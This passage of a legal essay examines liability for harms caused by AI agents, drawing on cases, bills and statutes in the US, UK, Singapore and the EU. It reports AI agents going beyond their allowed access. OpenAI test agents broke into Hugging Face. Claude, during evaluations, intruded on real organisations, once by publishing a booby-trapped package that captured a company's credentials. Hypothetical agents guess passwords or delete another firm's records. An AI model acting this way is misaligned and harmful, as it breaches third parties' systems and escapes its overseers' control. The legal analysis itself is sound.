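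Civil-liberties groups had asked the court to reject Amazon's broader reading, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. They had a good point, because the Act is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, and a definition of access that covered Perplexity might also cover the makers of other software people use to visit websites.

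The ruling doesn't settle what happens when an agent acts for no user. The opinion described an assistant that "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on a user's directions, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). No customer directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were working on tasks OpenAI had set in its own test. OpenAI looks like the party that accessed Hugging Face, whether access is attributed to the party whose machines make the connection or to the party that assigns the task. The hard question would be intent, which the Ninth Circuit didn't need to examine because Amazon's claim had already failed on access.

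Some intrusions may be harder to pursue after this ruling. Suppose Norwell, the furniture retailer in the earlier example, asks a browser agent like Comet's to find out what a rival pays for oak. The agent guesses the password to the rival's account with a timber merchant. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Norwell accessed the account because its browser made the connection, but Norwell never meant to enter it without permission. The developer may have known that its agent sometimes guesses passwords, but the developer didn't access the account, so neither company meets both parts of the test.

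A later court could avoid that result. The Ninth Circuit was deciding only whether Amazon would probably win on the evidence so far, and it expressly declined to give agents broad immunity. The case has gone back to the trial court. The safety group LASST's suit against OpenAI relies on California's hacking law, so a judge may also get to consider an intrusion that no user requested.

### Crimes that no human intended

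Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor called this problem "hard AI crime" in the title of a 2024 article. Krook adds that an agent might hire people. An agent with access to a payment card can already hire someone through an online labour platform such as Fiverr or Upwork. Another site, RentAHuman, was made for this purpose, and one agent there advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club door in Barcelona.

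An errand like that could also be part of a burglary. One person photographs a back door, another collects a van, and neither knows what the other is doing. Under criminal law, someone who gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime is guilty as if he had done it himself, and the helper, called an innocent agent, is not guilty. If an AI agent did the planning and its user asked for something lawful, the helpers are still not guilty, and there is no human planner to convict.

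Treating the AI's contribution as encouragement doesn't help, because an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and the law doesn't recognise such an intention in software. In *R v Chail* (2023), an English court sentenced a man who had gone to a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had replied, "I'm impressed." Krook argues that a person who gave him that kind of support would probably have been guilty as an accessory. In that case, at least, the court could punish the man because he had the intent himself.

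Krook would deal with the remaining cases by relaxing the mental element. Users and hired helpers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would be an offence. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability is easier to defend for developers, who can test and change their systems, than for hired helpers, for whom it is harsh. A courier who collects a parcel for an agent knows less about the plan than anyone else involved, and common knowledge that agents misbehave is a poor reason to convict him.

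### Quoine v B2C2

Contract law is easier to apply to machines. Dickinson Wright notes that, under a uniform law adopted in nearly every American state, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no human reviewed it. States of mind become relevant when one side wants to get out of the contract.

The leading case comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that placed orders automatically. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program, which then couldn't fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. The offers on the exchange thinned out. Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which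 was B2C2's price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2 who wrote almost all of its software, had deliberately set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price so that the program would always have a price to work from and B2C2 would be protected if it had to trade in an empty market. Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew this or should have known. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if that side only ought to have known of the mistake but behaved unconscionably. The problem was that no human on either side knew about the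 trades until they were over.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. It asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he chose the fallback price that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The court also counted anything that he, or whoever was running the software, learned before the trades. Without this rule, a firm could discover that its program was exploiting other people's errors and leave it running.

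Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected to the trial judge's similar approach, arguing that a programmer can't realistically know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The court replied that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind. On the evidence, Boonen hadn't. He thought such trades unlikely and had never considered the exchange's borrowers. To know of their mistake, he would have had to foresee what the court called "a perfect storm of events".

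Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the majority consisted of four judges. They had another reason for rejecting the defence of mistake, which was that, in their view, the customers were wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. A mistake of that sort doesn't make a contract void. Strictly speaking, the court therefore needed its ruling on programmers only to address the argument that B2C2 had acted unconscionably.

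The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be undone, because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. It didn't matter to him that nobody was watching when the software made the trades. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", lends his view some support. The majority thought the email irrelevant because Boonen wrote it after the contracts existed, and added that a man who had planned to exploit a mistake would hardly have reported it.

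### When nobody wrote the instruction

The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop its own responses. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on how the doctrine of mistake applies to other kinds of AI, describes deterministic programs as applying rules that somebody has already written. The judges could therefore trace the price to the man who chose it and ask why he did so. They limited their rule to contracts made by deterministic programs.

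Determinism is probably the wrong test, though. In *Quoine* the important fact was that a person had chosen the price. Engineers can turn off the randomness in a language model so that it gives more or less the same answer each time, but there would still be nobody to ask why it gave that answer, because its behaviour comes from training on a vast amount of text and practice tasks rather than from a rule someone wrote.

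Suppose Norwell tells a purchasing agent to restock its oak. A timber merchant has accidentally listed £400 boards at £4, and the agent orders all of them. If a human buyer had noticed the mistake and said nothing, the merchant could escape the contract. But the agent's developer has never heard of the merchant, and Norwell's staff only asked for oak. If a court applied *Quoine*, it would find that neither the developer nor the staff had the necessary knowledge, and Norwell would keep the boards. The result might be the same even if the agent had written in its log that the price was obviously wrong, unless someone at Norwell had read the log in time. Norwell would then have avoided the law of mistake altogether, as Low and Mik warned automated contracting might let firms do.

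Parts of the rule would still work. Because the court asked about types of mistake, the merchant could try to show that Norwell knew its agent tended to buy mispriced goods and was happy to let it. Later knowledge also counts, so Norwell's case would be weaker if it had seen the same thing happen last month. In a break-in case, a court taking this approach would look at what OpenAI's staff learned on 27 June. But the court in *Quoine* also asked whether the programmer was acting to exploit the mistake, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to exploit Hugging Face.

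Mance's approach works better for the timber purchase, because a judge can ask what a reasonable buyer would have thought of a £4 board without having to find a programmer. The majority's answer was that traders who let software deal for them have agreed to do without a last look at the terms, and a court shouldn't give them one afterwards. That is a serious consideration in a market that relies on quick and final trades, but it matters less for a shop buying wood.

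Mance's test would be hard to use in criminal law, however. Convicting people because a reasonable person would have realised what they didn't means convicting them for carelessness, which is rarely enough for a serious crime.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill announced on 1 October 2026, would nevertheless go some way in that direction. Sponsored by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut), it would apply one test to operators, who run agents, and another to developers.

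As MeriTalk summarises it, the bill would apply provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. Taken literally, this requires the software itself to be reckless, which makes little sense. Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, says users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, a prosecutor would no longer have to prove that the operator intended the intrusion, only that the operator knowingly ran the agent and consciously disregarded a serious risk.

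Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. "Reason to know" is a weaker requirement than recklessness, since it covers a developer who never thought about the danger but should have. It would exclude very few companies, because a model that is good at writing software can usually find some security flaws, and its developer will know that. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case.

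OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, and it knew that its models could hack. Under the developer's test, a prosecutor could focus on the weak containment and the decision to continue after the alert, without showing that anyone wanted the agents to get into another company's servers. The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block hacking offences by operators and developers. With that power, California might not have needed to rely on nuisance and consumer law to address a break-in.

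RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative website, objects that the people who commit a crime should answer for it. It compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. The comparison works for criminals who use AI as a tool, and the bill's test for developers, as MeriTalk describes it, doesn't obviously exclude those cases. It works badly for the July attack, because nobody meant to commit that crime, and so nobody would answer for it if only those who intend a crime can be held responsible.

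The penalties are harder to justify. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". American law sometimes punishes executives who intended no harm. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, but his fines came to $250. Sending someone to prison because he had reason to know about a danger would be a much bigger step. Participants in a congressional panel reported by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent simply because its agent broke the law. The bill would avoid that assumption, as its supporters might point out, by replacing intent with a duty to take precautions. But the duty would need to be clear enough for a developer to know when it has done enough, and "reasonable safeguards" is vague for a crime.

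Developers have meanwhile been trying to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can settle which of the two companies bears a loss, but it can't bind a victim who never agreed to it or prevent a prosecution.

Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his own party. If the bill hasn't become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

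## Negligence when the particular act could not be foreseen

A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, not on what the defendant intended, so it can succeed after many accidents where nobody could be convicted of a crime. An AI agent can cause a familiar kind of harm in a way nobody has seen before, so the number of accidents covered depends on how broadly courts define the kind of harm.

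### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The most confident account of how far negligence reaches is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), published in final form on 7 July 2026. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind any court, but the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). English judges have also adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*). Very few AI cases have reached the English courts, so lawyers arguing the first ones will probably rely heavily on the statement.

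AI is not a legal person, so the statement addresses which human or company is responsible. A contract between the parties usually settles who pays. Without one, negligence is the main basis for a claim. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures.

Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that the drafters consulted, summarises in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* how the statement treats different defendants. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays knows who will rely on it and for what. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about its customers' plans, and in most circumstances is unlikely to be liable for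 uses that were unforeseeable or that nobody tested enough.

The claimant must also prove causation, normally by showing that she would not have suffered the loss if the defendant had taken care. Even then, a later event may break the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer knows that criminals use knives, but it is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal made an independent decision. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that an AI developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

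The taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that its AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". If an AI agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a criminal's stabbing can, the victim might have nobody to sue, because software, unlike the criminal, can't be held liable.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That may be too simple, because an agent's acts are also harder to foresee when it can choose its own methods. The taskforce's two positions on developers are also hard to combine. Many agents run on general-purpose models, so a developer could cite the passage that protects makers of such models, while the victim could cite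 the passage on autonomous acts. Either way, the court would have to decide whether the agent's act was of a foreseeable kind. Whittaker accepts that how to treat highly autonomous systems is among the most difficult questions.

### What counts as the same kind of accident

Two British cases from the 1960s, one Scottish and one English, show how much freedom judges have in answering that. In Edinburgh, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took one of the lamps to explore. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy, aged eight, was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords reversed their decision. A child who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, and this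 child had, though more badly and in a stranger way than anyone would have expected. Lord Reid said that the danger came from a known source, and that the unforeseeable way the accident happened was no defence.

In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten liquid at about 800°C. The cover splashed no one when it fell, but a minute or two later the heat caused a chemical change in it that produced steam, and the liquid erupted over Doughty, who was standing nearby. Everybody knew that a falling object might splash someone, and Doughty argued that the eruption was the same danger, since either way hot liquid would burn somebody. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Nobody at the time knew that the cover could react like this, and the judges would not treat the eruption as another form of splashing.

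Doughty lost and the boy in Edinburgh won, but both results would have been reversed if the Court of Appeal had described Doughty's accident broadly and the Lords had described the boy's narrowly. Lawyers can distinguish the cases, for instance by pointing out that the lamp did harm because paraffin burns, which everyone knew. But no rule fixes how general the description should be, and judges have disagreed even about a single accident. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat outside a block of flats. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council needed to foresee only that children might fall through the planks. The trial judge and the House of Lords thought it should have expected them to meddle with the boat and get hurt somehow.

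Norwell, the furniture retailer whose storage agent deleted a supplier's records, would face the same uncertainty. The supplier, Castle Joinery, would describe the harm broadly and say that an agent with permission to delete files had deleted some that mattered, which almost anyone would foresee. Norwell would describe it narrowly and say that the agent had mistaken a joinery firm's archive for waste because two companies shared an account, which almost nobody would foresee. California's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" similarly depends on how broadly the attack is described.

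A defence like the one in *Doughty* is also available only until that kind of accident becomes known. Once chemists worked out what had happened in the vat, no other factory could claim that such an eruption was unforeseeable. Similarly, a developer whose test agents break into another company's servers in 2027 will struggle to claim that this is a new kind of event.

### Abungu's proposal and Karnow's objection

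Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes to settle the level of description for American cases in which an autonomous agent injures somebody and the victim sues its developer. In these cases, a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it and whether the harm was too remote (the question of proximate cause). Foreseeability can matter to all three questions. Abungu cites a survey by law professor Jonathan Cardi which found that most state courts consider the particular injury or risk when they decide on duty, while only a handful ask just whether the defendant's conduct created a general range of risk. A judge who considers the particulars can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it, just because the agent's mistake was unusual.

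Abungu proposes that when judges in those states decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, they treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it resulted from an agent being misused, malfunctioning or pursuing something other than what people intended (misalignment). Juries would still decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether the harm was too remote.

Abungu's main example is a hospital agent that schedules operations and gives a heart patient too low a priority, so the patient dies. At present, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated the error because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and in some states that might end the case. Under the proposed rule, the family would only have to show that the death fell within one of the three categories. In his other example, an agent that controls household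 devices turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and sets fire to something nearby. The resident would also not have to show that anyone could have predicted that the agent would turn on the stove.

Abungu favours victims because he thinks developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. Engineers define a problem by deciding what to leave out. In an example he borrows from Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, the designer of a coffee machine plans for water and beans to go in and coffee to come out, and ignores where the beans came from. AI developers likewise left out whether people could understand the system, since designs that nobody can interpret tend to perform better. Abungu argues that developers should not then be able to rely on that unpredictability in court.

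This is a good reply to a company that offers surprise as an excuse, but it is weaker evidence that the company was careless. Simple decision trees, one of the transparent alternatives Abungu mentions, can't do an agent's work, so in practice the developer's choice was whether to build an agent at all. Abungu himself says the technology works as it does because of these design choices. Since the argument applies equally to every developer, however careful, it is really an argument for liability without proof of carelessness.

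Curtis Karnow, a California judge, took the opposite view of foreseeability in a chapter of the 2016 book *Robot Law*. He argued that existing theories of negligence and strict liability would probably not apply to companies that sell or use truly autonomous robots, because foreseeability is central to both. By "autonomous" he meant more than operating without a human at the controls, and he did not think the drones of the time qualified. Abungu discusses other scholars who share this worry. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that people cannot know which precautions would be enough if they cannot forecast all the ways a system might do harm.

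Karnow's conclusion would follow if the defendant had to foresee how the machine would cause harm, but *Hughes* suggests that this is usually unnecessary. People who can't predict what a machine will do may still know what it can affect. For example, an agent could start a kitchen fire if it controlled a stove, but not if it could only read a calendar.

This reply gets weaker as agents gain more access. An agent with a web browser, a payment card and permission to write software might cause a nearly endless range of harms. A court could still say that "some harm" was foreseeable, but that is true of every such agent, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Abungu avoids this by covering only personal injury and leaving the rest to juries. When considering remoteness, a jury must then choose between the broad description and the narrow one, with no guidance from his proposal. The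 proposal also would not help Castle or Hugging Face, because deleted files and stolen passwords are not personal injuries.

### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Recent figures show how an event can be unpredictable in any one instance but quite predictable across many. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests in which its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

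141,006 runs ÷ 3 incidents = one incident in 47,002 runs

1,000,000 runs ÷ 47,002 ≈ 21 incidents

Four runs hit the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six runs in total. Counted by run, the rate is one in 23,501, or about 43 in a million. Both figures are rough because there were so few cases. Even if the three incidents were statistically independent, they would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 62 incidents per million runs.

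Nobody could have predicted how each break-in would happen. In one test, Claude published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry because it had concluded that the registry was part of the simulation. A security company's scanner automatically installed the package, which sent Claude the company's credentials. Claude had not known the company existed. But anyone with the overall figures could have said that another million similar runs would probably produce more break-ins, and roughly how many. Matthias thought statistical predictability was irrelevant because it does not guarantee against errors. Negligence law does not require a guarantee, so the figures are good evidence that someone who knew them could have foreseen break-ins of this kind.

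Anthropic did not know them in April, when the earliest incidents happened, and it began its review on 23 July. American courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so a claimant would have to show that Anthropic should have looked sooner. The forecast of 21 also assumes that nothing changes. All three incidents happened because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Correcting that should lower the rate a great deal, but testing a more capable model might raise it.

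The rate is less useful for judging whether Anthropic took reasonable care. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside her house. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in some thirty years, so another such hit was foreseeable, but the House of Lords held that the risk was small enough for a reasonable club to ignore. Under *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), however, people should not ignore even a small risk if they could easily remove it.

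American courts also weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the precautions that were available. Suppose, for illustration, that each incident did $500,000 of damage. The expected damage would be about $10.64 per run ($500,000 ÷ 47,002), or $1.5 million over all the runs that Anthropic reviewed. Any precaution that would have prevented all three incidents for less than $1.5 million would then have been worth taking. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including monitoring the logs in real time and checking every route to the internet before the tests began. That check looks cheap, so a claimant would do better to rely on the failure to make sure the environment was sealed than on the rate of one incident in 47,000 runs.

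### Reasonable care without an agreed standard

Courts usually judge a doctor or an architect against competent members of the same profession. The taskforce applies this standard to the use of AI, so a professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model, for failing to test its output, or even for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. Some professional bodies have started to issue guidance on AI, and Mishcon de Reya mentions the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors as an example.

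Developers of agents have no comparable settled practice. A court can look at what their competitors do, but a whole industry may be careless. Published accounts of failures should gradually provide a standard. Now that Anthropic has published its list, another developer can hardly claim that it never thought to check for open internet connections.

Negligence law is harder to apply to users. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst argued that this is because AI tools put code that people can't readily understand between a decision-maker and the consequences. For example, a doctor whose software finds signs of cancer in scans may know how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. She loses much of the software's benefit if she overrules it whenever she disagrees, but she isn't checking it at all if she always follows it. People also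 find it difficult to stay alert while supervising a system that is nearly always right.

Selbst was writing about tools that advise people, but Norwell's manager is in a similar position to those people. The manager could not have explained why the agent was deleting a particular folder. But he decided what the agent could access and whether anyone would read its log, and a court can judge those decisions without understanding the model. A user like him mostly has to exercise reasonable care before the agent starts work.

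In England, a claimant sometimes does not need to prove that the AI's user was careless. An employer must provide a safe system of work and a hospital must treat its patients safely, and neither can delegate this duty. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's conclusion that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm its AI does in breach of it, even if allowing the AI to be used was not negligent. If Abungu's heart patient had died in an English hospital, the family might therefore do better to sue the hospital than the developer.

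### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

Even if Castle proves that Norwell should have tested its agent for another week, Castle must still show that the extra testing would have saved the files. This may be hard because the agent might behave differently every time, and nobody can reliably reconstruct why it deleted them.

The taskforce doubts that this is any worse than the problems courts already face in other fields. It points to industrial disease and medical negligence cases in which several parties carelessly contributed to one injury, and the claimant may only have to prove that a defendant's carelessness "materially contributed" to the damage. That test would help a claimant who could show that a developer, a deployer and a software supplier had all been careless, but not one who couldn't show that any of them had been.

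Abungu mentions a different solution, moving the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct has deprived the claimant of evidence. In *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), one of the cases he cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A company that runs an agent without keeping usable logs arguably deprives claimants of evidence in a similar way. Such a rule might help many victims more than a broad definition of foreseeability would.

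A defendant can also point to the victim's own mistakes. Under English law, contributory negligence reduces damages but never removes liability. Castle had left its records and their backups in an account that another company paid for, so a court might well award it less than its full loss.

### California's AB 316

California has legislated on one small part of the problem. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue under this law that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

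Hardly anyone had tried this defence. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for senators before the vote, found no case in which it had succeeded. Its example of an attempt is from Canada, where in 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount and later argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

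The technology lobby group TechNet and California's Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude legitimate evidence of how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained available. As enacted, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* expressly lets a defendant use any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others.

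A developer in California therefore can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Much the same evidence would support either argument. Norwell and its developer could also still blame each other, as long as neither blamed the software.

The statute probably matters most when a defendant claims that the agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation. A developer should no longer be able to avoid liability on that ground alone, which is close to the position the UK taskforce reached by reasoning from older cases. But the statute still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, so judges will have to decide which causation arguments it rules out.

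### Singapore's discussion paper

Lawyers in Singapore have been more open about what negligence law may leave unresolved. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened a working group of more than twenty people from the legal community and published the results in May 2026 as *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes that the paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

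Most of the group thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They were more worried than the UK taskforce about whether victims could use these rules in practice. Between the company that trains a model and the person it harms, there may be separate suppliers of tools, platforms and finished agents, a business that deploys the agent, and an individual who uses it. A victim may not be able to afford to find out which of them made the mistake, and trade secrets may prevent it. IMDA suggests studying simpler procedures for resolving disputes, and legal presumptions that would reduce what claimants have to prove.

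The group also considered a hypothetical agent that operates a computer, departs from its instructions and causes losses to outsiders. It thought it could be difficult to identify who was at fault, decide whether their conduct fell below the required standard, and show that the loss was not too remote. It could not agree on a simple answer for the case where everyone takes the relevant precautions and the agent still does harm in an unexpected way. IMDA lists that case for further study. It thinks the relevant factors may include transparency, whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent, and whether the companies that benefit from the agent also carry the risk.

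That last factor goes beyond negligence, which depends on who was careless, not on who made money. In England, by contrast, the taskforce accepts that where nobody is at fault and no strict liability applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", as Freshfields quotes it. David McIlwaine of Pinsent Masons says the statement rejects the idea of a legal vacuum, and he is right in the sense that English law always produces an answer. But when everybody has been careful, the victim bears the loss. That is hard to justify to a business like Castle, which had no say in whether Norwell used an agent and no share in the savings Norwell hoped to make.

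## The European Union's new product liability rules

Manufacturers in the European Union have been liable for defective products since 1985, even if nobody was careless, but lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles that it does. Each member state has to pass laws to put the directive into effect. These laws will cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a start date that *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. An AI agent that went on sale earlier stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. No court has applied the new rules yet.

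### Who answers for the software

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or a remote server, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The column should have said two to five minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be harder to classify, because the advice is information but the chatbot is software. An AI agent that caused damage by turning up a boiler would be an easier case, because the damage would come from the software's operation rather than from information it provided.

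The victim can sue the company that made the agent, a company that sells it under its own name, or the maker of a defective component, which probably includes the developer of the underlying language model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer is liable too. Each is liable for the whole loss, and they can divide it among themselves later. The victim therefore doesn't have to find out which supplier made the mistake, which removes much of what worried the working group in Singapore. People who supply free, open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their software into a commercial product is not.

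### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, its instructions and how people can be expected to use or misuse it. A manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

The directive adds a factor that matters for AI, the effect of any ability to go on learning after release. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) concludes that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". That is nearly the reverse of Matthias's view of the learning lift, because here selling something that keeps learning counts against the manufacturer. (Matthias's executive would still get nothing, since a missed meeting is a purely financial loss.)

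An agent isn't defective just because it did harm, and it is hard to say what the public is entitled to expect of one. A court could compare a home agent with a careful person, a rival agent or an ordinary thermostat, and reach a different answer each time. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) cites Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French law professor who argued that showing a defect in an algorithm would probably be too difficult in most cases.

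### Disclosure and presumptions

The new rules on evidence address part of Borghetti's objection. The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But if she requests disclosure and has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents for this purpose, and the court can require them to be easy to understand. Judges must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

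A court will presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes lacking the logs that the law requires, so a manufacturer gains little by keeping poor records.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

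A further presumption, clearly written with AI in mind, applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. She then needs to show only that the product is likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

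National laws already differ on the details. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", which would make the presumption easier to obtain. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so courts may have to decide whether the omission is allowed.

In Germany, the argument was about secrecy. At a hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the chamber of industry and commerce wanted better protection for trade secrets, while the consumer federation wanted victims to get disclosure before they sued. Claimants still have to sue first, but A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that after the hearing parliament added an expert review to protect secrets and extended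 disclosure orders to third parties, such as suppliers.

### The defence that nobody could have known

The directive gives the manufacturer several defences. It can show, for instance, that it never placed the product on the market or that a legal requirement caused the defect. It can also show that the defect probably arose after the sale, but this defence rarely works for software. It doesn't cover defects due to software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates. The manufacturer also can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to the victim.

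A manufacturer can still rely on unforeseeability through the "development risk" defence, which requires it to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is harder to establish than a defence to negligence, because the court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer or a reasonable competitor knew.

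A manufacturer can also lose the defence after the sale. The article refers to both the moment of sale and the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, but the matching recital mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a developer that can still update its agent will lose the defence once a researcher publishes a flaw, even if nobody could have found it at launch.

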